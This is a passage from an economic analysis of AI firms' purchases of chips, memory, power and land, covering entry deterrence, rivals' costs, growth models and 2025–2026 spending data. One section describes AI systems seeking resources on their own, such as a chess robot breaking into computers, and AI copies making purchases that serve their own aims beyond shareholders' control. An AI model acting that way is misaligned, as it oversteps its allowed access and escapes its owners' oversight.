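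The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a digital mind on 20 watts or less would cost less than a fifth of a cent an hour. Some AI models already come close to 20 watts. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, Nvidia's test with 57.5 agents per chip used about 26 watts per agent, although those agents can't do everything a person can. On the same assumption, the leading models, with one to five agents per chip, need 300 to 1,500 watts per agent.

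Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a copy, so a firm with profitable copies will keep buying it even if the price rises steeply. A copy that needs a whole chip might cost $5 an hour to run and do work worth $50 an hour. Doubling the price of electricity would add 12 cents an hour to its cost. The firm would keep the copy running until electricity reached about $30 a kilowatt-hour, hundreds of times what most households and factories pay. As more copies compete for the same customers, the price of the work falls, and so does the most a firm would pay for power.

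High prices would encourage people to build power stations. According to Shulman, the best solar panels generate the energy used to make them in less than a year, and in a sunny desert this can take about eight months. Even a rapid expansion would take longer than that, because manufacturers have to spend energy on new factories before those factories produce anything.

He nonetheless thinks that much better technology could let solar capacity double every month or so. He argues that the price of solar panels has already fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and that another tenfold improvement seems possible. Robots would have to do much of the building. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000, and he expects one with good enough software to replace several factory workers and pay for itself in well under a year. This forecast depends on AI that can run factories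 and control robots at least as well as people do, so it is much more speculative than his estimate of what a chip might earn.

If a solar farm produces an average of 10 watts per square metre of its site, one chip drawing 1.5 kilowatts needs 150 square metres. A million chips need 150 square kilometres, about two and a half times the area of Manhattan. A mind as efficient as the brain would need two square metres, so a firm could run 75 such minds on the land needed for one chip.

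Shulman also calculates how much computing sunlight could power. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, thousands of times what humanity now uses. Collecting 5–10% of it would give each living person more than a million watts, enough to run 50,000 minds at 20 watts each. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, and beyond some point the planet would become too hot to live on. He therefore expects waste heat to be the hardest limit to overcome on Earth, and thinks computing would eventually have to move into space because of it.

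Long before that, firms would need permission to build. Shulman says building restrictions in New York and San Francisco have raised housing prices to several times construction costs. He doesn't think such rules would prevent rapid building everywhere, because a government that allowed it could collect enormous revenue. Dubai grew by making it easy to build and do business, and he expects other places to do the same for data centres and factories. Firms would then bid most for land where they could build quickly, even if it was far from their customers. Elsewhere, cheap digital lawyers could help firms with the paperwork, but they could also help neighbours object.

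## When would buying turn into a race against rivals?

The software company in the previous section stopped buying chips when the last one earned only what it cost. A company with rivals may have reasons to go further. It might build before customers arrive, so that nobody else finds the market worth entering. It might buy up memory or power so that rivals go short, or break rules to get its data centre running first. Copying affects each of these three strategies differently, although people call them all aggressive.

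### Building before the customers arrive

When an American court ruled against the aluminium maker Alcoa in 1945, Judge Learned Hand remarked that nothing had compelled the company to keep "doubling and redoubling capacity" before others entered the field. *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (Spence, 1977) explains why a company might do so anyway. If established firms can produce enough to make a newcomer unprofitable, the newcomer stays away, even if some of that capacity stands idle. Capacity deters entry partly because the firms can't undo the investment.

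*Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust* (Holt and Scheffman, 1988) gives an example of why this matters. An established firm and a possible newcomer can both produce for $4 a unit. The price is $10 minus $2 for each unit they make in total. The newcomer can make only one unit and has a fixed cost of $1. The established firm threatens to keep making 1.5 units even if the newcomer enters, which would push the price down to $5 and leave the newcomer with no profit. But once the newcomer has entered, the established firm would make $1.50 above its production costs by carrying out the threat and $2 by cutting back to one unit. The newcomer can work out that the established firm would cut back, so it enters.

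Now suppose the established firm first spends $4 on equipment that it can't resell and that lowers its production cost to $2 a unit. If the newcomer enters, the firm makes $4.50 before equipment costs by producing 1.5 units and only $4 by cutting back, so it would carry out its threat. The newcomer therefore stays away, and the firm sells two units at $6 each. After subtracting production costs and the $5.50 spent on new and old equipment, its profit is $2.50, compared with 50 cents if it had let the newcomer in.

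Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, studied how an established firm's earlier decisions shape what a newcomer expects to happen after entry. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, he showed that Spence's idle capacity relied on a threat the firm would not want to carry out. Spare machines don't deter a newcomer who expects them to stay switched off. However, Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) found in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* that idle capacity can still make sense when building takes time.

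Copying makes a firm's threat to flood the market easier to believe. A firm with idle chips can fill them with copies in minutes, while a firm with an empty factory must first hire workers, which a newcomer would see. Owning the chips also gives the firm a reason to keep running them at lower prices in a price war. In the first section's example, the price of a chip came to 91 cents an hour and its electricity to 12 cents, so a newcomer needs to earn more than $1.03 an hour to justify buying one. Leaving aside upkeep, a firm that already owns the chip is better off running it than switching it off as long as the work brings in more than 12 cents an hour.

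This reasoning fails if the chip has other uses. If the owner could rent it out for $1.50 an hour, using it to fight a price war costs $1.50 an hour in lost rent, and the owner has the same reason to back down as anyone else. Chips are therefore a weaker commitment than they look when other firms are eager to rent them. A half-built data centre, or a 15-year lease on one in a remote place, is harder to get out of. Holt and Scheffman add that early investment is risky if technology changes, because a newcomer can plan everything from scratch. For example, a firm that enters next year can buy the newer chips available then.

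Building early can even backfire. If firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, a firm that lowers its production cost will want to charge less. Its rival then cuts its price too, and both may earn less than before.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Capacity competition in differentiated oligopolies* cites a 2018 study by Cookson, which found that casinos' capacity expansions made planned entry by rivals less likely to succeed. However, incumbent US airlines facing possible entry by Southwest more often tried to deter it with low prices than with extra capacity.

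### When both firms build

The established firm in that example could move first. If two firms decide at the same time, both may build more than either would like. Suppose each can build a small or a large data centre, with these yearly profits in billions of dollars:

| | Rival builds small | Rival builds large |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds small | Firm 4, rival 4 | Firm 1, rival 6 |
| Firm builds large | Firm 6, rival 1 | Firm 2, rival 2 |

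If the rival builds small, the firm earns 6 by building large and 4 by building small. If the rival builds large, the firm earns 2 by building large and 1 by building small. Building large is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore build large and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had built small. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, thinks that large AI firms are in this position, because falling behind could end a company while overinvesting only costs it money. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, written from an investor's viewpoint, similarly attributes much of the hurry to rivalry. It argues that if there were only one AI company, that company would wait for some revenue, see how its cooling systems performed, and put power stations in the right places before building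 more.

Whether the table describes AI depends first on how many customers a larger firm would win from a smaller one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates something related, which is how market share changes when one developer's model pulls ahead. Evenly matched developers each have 27% of the market. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability rises to 46%, and one that falls 0.3 behind drops to 14%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, a developer level with its rivals would prefer an even chance of moving ahead or falling behind to staying level.

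Those numbers are similar to the 6 and the 1 in the table, but the lead doesn't last. It changes hands eight to twelve times a year when releasing a model is cheap, and two or three times when it is expensive. No developer ends up with the whole market. These estimates also concern leads that come from having a better model, and more chips produce such a lead only if the developer can use them to make a better model. A data centre takes two years to build, so it is an odd way to compete for a lead that changes every few months, unless the firm expects to need it in every round.

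The profits when both firms build large matter just as much. If demand grows so fast that each earns 5 instead of 2, neither regrets building, and the expansion is ordinary growth rather than a race. If each earns only 0.5, a firm whose rival has committed to building large does better to stay small and earn 1. The firms then compete to commit first, and one of them ends up staying small.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. If they are right, overspending could also be fatal, and Goswami's contrast between a fatal mistake and a merely expensive one is too sharp. A cautious firm would then have more reason to stay small than his argument allows.

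Now suppose the two firms make this choice every year, and each stays small for as long as the other does. A firm that expands first gains 2 that year and loses 2 in every later year, because both firms are large from then on. Staying small is better if the firm gives the later losses, taken together, more weight than the first year's gain. Firms in most industries would. A firm that expects next year's models to decide the winner permanently would not, so that belief can start a race even if it is false. Restraint also requires the firms to notice each other's orders quickly. They couldn't simply sign an agreement to build less, because competition law generally treats that as a cartel.

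### Keeping inputs from a rival

A firm can also hurt its rivals by making their inputs more expensive. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that this is often a better strategy than selling below cost to drive a rival out. The strategy can be profitable even if the rival stays in the market, because the rival produces less as soon as its costs rise. The stronger firm can then raise its price without first losing money in a price war.

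The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. In the earlier example, the leader had a running cost of $5 an hour and could charge only about $12, because a rival could do the same work for that much. It sold 8,600 hours of work every hour and made about $60,000. Suppose the leader now buys so much memory that the rival's cost rises to $15 and the leader's own rises to $6. The leader can charge $15, sell 8,000 hours and make $72,000. If the extra buying raised its own cost to $8 instead, it would make only $56,000, less than it made before buying the memory.

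Salop and Scheffman's *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) applies their model to this kind of "overbuying". The strategy requires a buyer large enough to move the market price and suppliers who can't quickly make more. High-bandwidth memory meets the second condition better than most goods, at least for a few years.

A firm can also pay a supplier not to supply its rivals. Alcoa, for example, made agreements with electric utilities to keep power from other aluminium makers. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes this as buying market power from the utilities instead of electricity.

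A supplier has a good reason to refuse an exclusive contract, because it would lose a customer. Suppose a chip buyer earns $60 million without a rival and $35 million with one. It would pay at most $25 million for exclusivity. If the chip maker could earn an extra $30 million by selling to both firms, it would refuse. Chicago School economists used this kind of argument to claim that rational firms would not sign exclusive contracts just to keep out a more efficient competitor.

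Kitamura, Matsushima and Sato (2013), in *How Does Downstream Firms' Efficiency Affect Exclusive Supply Agreements?*, found an exception that could matter for AI. A newcomer that needs fewer inputs per unit of output buys less from the supplier, and it also takes customers from an incumbent that buys more per unit. If a newcomer's software needed so few chips that the chip maker would gain only $15 million from its arrival, any payment between $15 million and $25 million would make both the buyer and the chip maker better off. Suppliers might therefore be most willing to exclude a developer with an unusually efficient model. The effect weakens if the newcomer is so efficient that it lowers prices a lot and the market expands. Whether that happens depends on how strongly customers respond to cheaper work, which nobody has measured well for AI.

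Copying makes it more tempting to buy inputs just to keep them from rivals. A company that employs people can still hire more staff when it can't get new computers, but a company whose workers are copies can't add any without more hardware. Denying inputs to rivals also costs less than it used to, because the buyer can run its own copies on every chip it buys, whereas an aluminium maker that hoarded ore would eventually have had more than it could use. This also makes denial hard to prove, since the hoarded chips are in use like those in any other data centre.

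*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that European competition authorities have named access to computing, cloud services and data among the ways firms might shut out competitors.

### Can a small lead become a large one?

Firms would race harder for a lead that grows, which happens only if being ahead makes a firm grow faster. Firms can use profits from copies to buy chips, which run more copies and earn more profits. Suppose two firms start with 100,000 chips each, and one adds 60% a year while the other adds 40%. After ten years, the first has 11 million chips and the second 2.9 million. But if both add 50% a year and one starts 10% larger, it is still 10% larger after ten years.

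Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this question for whole economies. It assumes AI that can do all work, including physical work, so that an economy can use its output to make more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the essay's simple model, an economy that starts at size *Y*<sub>0</sub> has, after *t* years, a size of

*Y* = *Y*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − *k* · *Y*<sub>0</sub> · *t*)

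where *k* sets the speed. Take two economies of size 60 and 40, with *k* at 1/600. After nine years, the first has grown tenfold to 600 and the second has grown to only 100, so the leader's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula reaches infinity in the tenth year, so it can describe only part of the journey.

Forethought then raises objections to the argument. Because countries trade, a leader with less than half of world output would face a larger bloc that could grow faster. No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be costly at first. Forethought takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

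A single company would have a harder time, though Forethought finds the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might protect by buying most of the world's computing capacity. It would then need more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which are worth about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of equipment that could build more of itself, and that stock doubled every month, the stock would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If the stock doubled every year, the company would need almost nine years to overtake everyone else, and by then rivals would probably have equally good AI. Forethought thought monthly doubling was unlikely when it published the essay, but later added that the scenario looks more plausible if AI improves itself a great deal before the building starts.

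The size of the prize depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in two ways that robots directed by capable AI could at first double in number in about a year. The first estimate starts from American manufacturers, which add about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the capital would take about two years to reproduce itself, and better management by AI might halve that time. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. The robot pays for itself in five months, but building new factories in a hurry is expensive, which lengthens the doubling time to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note, and one passage gives an initial doubling time of a few years.

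In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used government tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other, and also found that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because both assume that AI can already do every physical job and both rely on data about American industry. Binder expects a slow start because today's economy has few autonomous robots, and he thinks electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

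*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, so the trend may not last. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if humanoid makers bought the world's whole current supply, they could make only about 500,000 robots a year.

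Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would add only modestly to the workforce. The estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production later. A forum post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, similarly allows three to five years for industry to convert to robot production before the robots' own output takes over.

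A firm with a lead in digital workers would therefore spend its first few years buying most of what it needs from other companies. Its lead can grow during that time only if its copies earn more per chip than its rivals' do and suppliers don't take the difference by raising their prices.

### Breaking rules to get there first

Waiting for a permit is expensive if the chips could already be running. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips would earn $1 per chip-hour above its running costs. A year's delay would cost its owner $876 million, so a $50 million fine for starting without the permit would hardly matter. Copying raises the cost of delay because a firm with copies can use all the chips from the first day, while a firm that has to recruit would have left many idle anyway. Forethought mentions worse possibilities, including cyberattacks on a rival's development work.

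Copying may also remove a safeguard, depending on how the developer trained the model. A large company that breaks the law usually needs many employees to go along with it, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. Copies of an obedient model would do neither. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse illegal orders, every copy is likely to refuse the same order, and the company would probably not find a less scrupulous one.

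Rule-breaking could also start with the copies themselves. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a general reason for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system needs space, time, matter and energy to achieve any goal, and it can usually do better with more of them. A system that chooses whatever best serves its goal will therefore try to get more resources, even if nobody gave it that aim. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which might break into other computers for the processing power to win more games unless its designers took care to prevent it. Such a system could trade or explore instead of stealing, but the goal of winning at chess does not include avoiding harm to others.

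The argument applies only partly to firms. More chips, power and land make almost anything a firm wants to do easier, but they cost money. A firm that seeks profit stops buying when another chip costs more than it earns, and its owners can take the remaining money out as dividends and spend it on something else. Omohundro's robot has no owners to return money to. Managers sometimes prefer a bigger company to a more profitable one, and the firm then behaves more like the robot until its shareholders or lenders object.

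Omohundro himself wrote that property rights push the search for resources toward trade and away from theft, as long as someone keeps checking that the laws work. Competitors bid up the price of chips, which makes hoarding expensive. But in a market like the one in the table, they also punish a firm that holds back, so even a firm with no interest in size for its own sake would build large.

His argument is stronger for a company run entirely by copies, like the one Patel imagined. If the copies choose what to buy and the shareholders can't follow their reasoning, the shareholders may be unable to stop purchases that serve the copies' own aims. This failure of control inside the firm could happen even without a rival.

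### What slows a race

*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, finds that a dominant developer has stronger reasons to expand its computing capacity than developers who share the profits with rivals. Competing developers also respond more to the cost of energy. Sequoia Capital's claim that a lone company would build slowly can still be true, because that claim is about speed. A monopolist may eventually want more chips because it keeps all the profit, but be in less of a hurry to buy them. In *Power Couple?*, competition makes little difference when the potential market is very large, because developers then build mainly to serve it.

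Open models reduce the reward for being ahead in software, because they limit the leader's markup as a less efficient rival does. If open models catch up after six months, the leader has six months to recover what it spent. But every firm that downloads a free model needs chips to run it, so open models could intensify a race to buy chips even if they weaken the race to build the best model.

Powerful suppliers can slow the buyer with the most money. They can ration their products, refuse exclusive contracts, or raise prices enough to take much of the buyer's profit, leaving it less to reinvest. Greenblatt and Mallen, writing about how AI might gain power, point out that a developer that wants far more chips than the world now makes needs new chip factories, which take a long time to build. It would also depend on companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest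 chips. They think this could give ASML and the Dutch government a say in how AI develops. But they also think it more likely than not that a developer can get far enough ahead with existing factories, in which case suppliers would be less able to slow it.

Competition law works best against exclusive contracts, because they leave a written record. Kitamura and colleagues mention that the US Federal Trade Commission stopped a drug company from enforcing ten-year exclusive agreements for an essential ingredient. The law is less useful against a firm that builds a lot. In Holt and Scheffman's example, the investment that kept the newcomer out left customers with the same price and output as before, and total gains to customers and firms rose from $5.50 to $6.50 because the established firm became more efficient. If the equipment had cost between $5 and $6 instead of $4, it would still have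 kept the newcomer out, but total gains would have fallen. A court would need to know the firm's costs very precisely to distinguish these cases.

Permit rules slow building by making firms wait for approval and for a grid connection, but only where the rules apply. Binder argues that if a state or country refuses permission, the building and its profits will move to a neighbouring one. Firms may also race for permits when they are scarce. If a region can connect only three large data centres to its grid, a firm may apply early for all three places, whether or not it has the chips to fill them.

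Lenders slow a race by charging higher interest when they doubt that the customers will come. Borrowing $40,000 for a chip costs $2,000 a year at 5% interest, or about 23 cents an hour. At 15%, it costs 68 cents an hour, which would wipe out the profit on many routine uses. Higher rates do less to restrain firms that can pay for chips out of their existing profits. They can also fail to slow a race when suppliers lend to or invest in their own customers. Goswami describes money that moves among a few AI firms and comes back as demand, so a chip maker may have funded some of the orders that a lender sees on its books.

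## Do AI companies' purchases fit the prediction?

If demand for copyable workers drives AI companies' purchases, spending on chips, memory, power and sites should rise as agents become able to do more work. It should also run ahead of current sales, because a data centre ordered today will serve customers two years from now. And if the companies are racing each other, they should try to secure supplies before their rivals do. The purchases of 2025 and 2026 fit the first two expectations fairly well and the third only in some cases. But several other motives would have led to many of the same purchases, so the size of the spending is, by itself, weak evidence that demand for copyable workers drives it.

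### Spending and commitments

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a lower Bloomberg count of $359 billion, up from $31 billion a decade ago. The two counts may treat leased equipment differently.

The companies raised their plans for 2026 as the year went on. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the figures in this table, which are in billions of dollars:

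| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–740 |

The October total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). In July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion, but it cut that by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

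A rough calculation shows how far this spending is ahead of sales. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres. If all four companies split $730 billion the same way, and the data centres last 20 years, their 2026 purchases would have to bring in about $92 billion a year to recover their price, before electricity, staff or interest. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter costs come to nearly $40 billion a year. Together, these two customers' spending would roughly cover the yearly amount needed for the 2026 purchases, but leave nothing for equipment bought in earlier years. The calculation overstates the gap a little, since part of Amazon's spending isn't for its cloud business, but the companies clearly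 need either many other customers or a lot of growth.

Meanwhile, the spending has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Fitzgerald finds that their combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

The commitments are larger still. At the end of October, the same four companies and Oracle had committed to about $1.3 trillion in leases that hadn't started and $1.9 trillion in other orders, including equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year before.

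The $3 trillion is a poor measure of how much the companies will buy soon. Some of the leases run for 30 years, so a $30 billion lease might add only $1 billion a year. The total also includes hardware that Meta sells, content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, and inventory at Alphabet. Bloomberg counted $2.4 trillion in July, excluding Oracle.

Epoch AI estimates that US spending on computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The estimate includes data centre construction, networking equipment, and firms' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Some of that above-trend spending may be unrelated to AI.

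The timing of the spending fits the prediction less well. Stewart notes that the large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, in line with an earlier projection. If the companies were responding to what agents can do, we would expect spending to jump when agents became useful, rather than climb steadily from a time when models could do little more than chat. The companies may have planned for agents years ahead, but we can't tell from a steady trend whether they did or had other motives.

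### Memory and power

The clearest attempt to secure supplies came in October 2025, when OpenAI signed letters of intent for memory with the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix. DIGITIMES reports that OpenAI wanted as many as 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, for its Stargate data centres. TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* relays an estimate that the order could take up to 40% of the world's DRAM output, much of it as high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips.

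The letters did not oblige anyone to buy or deliver anything, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* stresses. Contract prices for DRAM still surged afterwards, and in December the American manufacturer Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand. The two Korean companies make about 70% of the world's DRAM, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so other buyers had few other suppliers.

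OpenAI's letters probably weren't the only cause of the rise in memory prices. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory speed of the AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, and with demand growing that fast, prices might have risen anyway. DRAM contract prices were about 90% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, according to Matsuoka (2026), *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, a set of scenarios by a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

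Power use is growing too, though more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the demand of New York state. The record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres of all kinds would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, compared with about 485 in 2025. That is about 16% growth a year, while the four companies' spending is growing by more than 70%. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the agency's total includes data centres not used for AI. The agency also expects late grid connections to hold back construction, so the companies may want more power than they will get.

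### Who uses the chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies best known for AI models, rent almost all the hardware they use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five leading American developers in December 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number running at the time if new chips take three months to install.

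| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

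On this assumption, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 22% of the AI compute that was running. If installation takes six months, fewer chips were running and their share was 30%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives this range as 20–30%.

Much of the rest went to older businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud division, which rents chips to other firms and runs Google's models for business customers. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025 were running recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and ads a user sees.

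OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and running finished models. If the other four leading developers did the same, the five together used about 19% of the world's AI chips to run models for users, some of whom wanted only to chat rather than to have work done. Demand for digital workers therefore accounted for a modest part of the chips in use at the end of 2025, unless cloud customers were running many agents of their own.

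OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute is probably growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% between them and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its spending on chips every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

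### Is demand outrunning supply?

The main evidence that customers want more digital work than the chips can supply is Epoch AI's estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from Google's reports of how many tokens it processes and from the research firm Exponential View's estimate for all providers.

Epoch AI also estimated how much heavy users might want. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million tokens of output per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million tokens of output from an open model. At those rates, the roughly 14 million programmers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Nvidia's newest chips could produce only about 500 million a second from very long texts,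 so the upper end would exceed supply. But Meta and Apple are two of the richest companies in the world, and most employers won't give a programmer $300 of tokens a day.

The tenfold growth is also doubtful. Matsuoka collected Google's own figures, which rise from 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025 to 3,200 trillion in May 2026, a 6.7-fold increase. Over the last seven months of that period, annualized growth was only 4.7-fold.

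Matsuoka argues that all such token counts overstate demand. Google adds AI summaries to search results whether or not anyone asks for them. Customers who switch to a service such as OpenRouter add to its total without using more AI, and Chinese developers sell some tokens below cost. Agents also reread the same text many times, which careful customers can reduce. Companies also tend to publish token counts when the numbers are impressive. Allowing for all this, he estimates that underlying demand is growing two- to threefold a year, which would be slower than the growth in supply. His estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows that token counts are weak evidence of how fast demand is growing.

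Prices are better evidence, because they rise when buyers want more than sellers have. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen about 30% so far in 2026, though more expensive memory may account for part of the increase. Anthropic also reduced its customers' quotas at busy hours. In October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

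One contract suggests that the scarcity rent can be very high. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one. That is at most $5.70 an hour, or $50,000 a year, for the equivalent of one H100, a chip that once sold for about $30,000. The payment also covers buildings, power and the share of the second site, but a company would be unlikely to agree to it if it had little work for the chips.

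### What early buyers gain

Companies that already own chips may be able to undercut newcomers. Matsuoka compares the two groups by the cost of moving a petabyte of data out of a chip's memory, since memory speed usually limits how fast a model can generate text.

A newcomer in 2026 pays about $55,000 for a GB300 chip and about $27,500 more for the server, network and building around it. Spread over four years, that comes to $2.35 an hour. Electricity adds 15 cents and operating costs 25 cents, for a total of $2.75. The chip moves nearly 16 petabytes in that hour, at 17.4 cents per petabyte. An established firm with an older H100 that it has already paid off spends 32 cents an hour and moves six petabytes, at 5.4 cents per petabyte, so the newcomer's cost per petabyte is 3.2 times as high.

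In 2027, a faster generation of chips narrows the gap to 1.9 times. By 2029 the gap widens again to more than three times, because established firms will have paid off the chips they bought in 2025. If memory stays expensive until 2030, the gap exceeds four times. An established firm could then deter newcomers with low prices, as theories of early building describe.

For now this advantage is small in practice, because few of the old chips exist. By the end of 2026, an owner paying off chips over four years would have paid off only those delivered before the end of 2022. Epoch AI's shipment estimates include only about 39,000 H100s from that period, while the world had the equivalent of some 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. As long as customers need far more capacity than the old chips provide, the cost of new chips determines the price, and owners of old chips earn a large profit instead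 of driving competitors out. Far more chips were delivered in 2025, so the advantage could matter a good deal by 2029.

The model also implies that 2026 was an expensive year to buy and that 2027 will be the best year. A company that cared only about low costs at the end of the decade would have waited. Companies that bought record amounts in 2026 presumably either had immediate work for the chips or were afraid to wait. The model has one author and assumes many prices, so it is more reliable on the direction of the gap than on its exact size.

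### Other reasons to buy

AI companies buy some of their chips to train larger models. If training were their main reason for buying chips, the share of compute that runs finished models would stay low as they added chips, and orders would continue even if customer demand stopped growing. At OpenAI, that share has risen, as research and training went from more than half of its compute in 2024 to about half in 2025.

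Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax each used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, such as experiments. As agents take over research, demand for research compute will become harder to separate from demand for digital workers, because an agent that runs experiments is a copied worker even if the company's accounts list its chips under research.

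Companies may instead be buying chips for advertising and cloud computing, which does explain many of the chips already in use. If advertising were behind the new orders, companies would cut them when advertising slowed. Google's search revenue growth fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, but Alphabet kept its plan to spend $195–205 billion. Amazon also kept its spending plan, even though its advertising growth fell short of expectations.

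Cloud computing fits the record much better. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48%. But this is only partly a rival explanation, because some cloud customers rent chips to run agents. To distinguish ordinary cloud business from digital labour, one would need to know what customers do with the chips. Rising sales of storage and databases would point to ordinary business, although Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of those services. Long sessions in which a model works with tools would be better evidence of digital labour. The cloud companies could publish such figures but mostly haven't so far.

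Credit is harder to assess. In late November 2026, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Smaller firms can borrow against large firms' commitments. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes how a developer borrows against a long lease that a technology company has signed, and builds the data centre before the company has paid anything.

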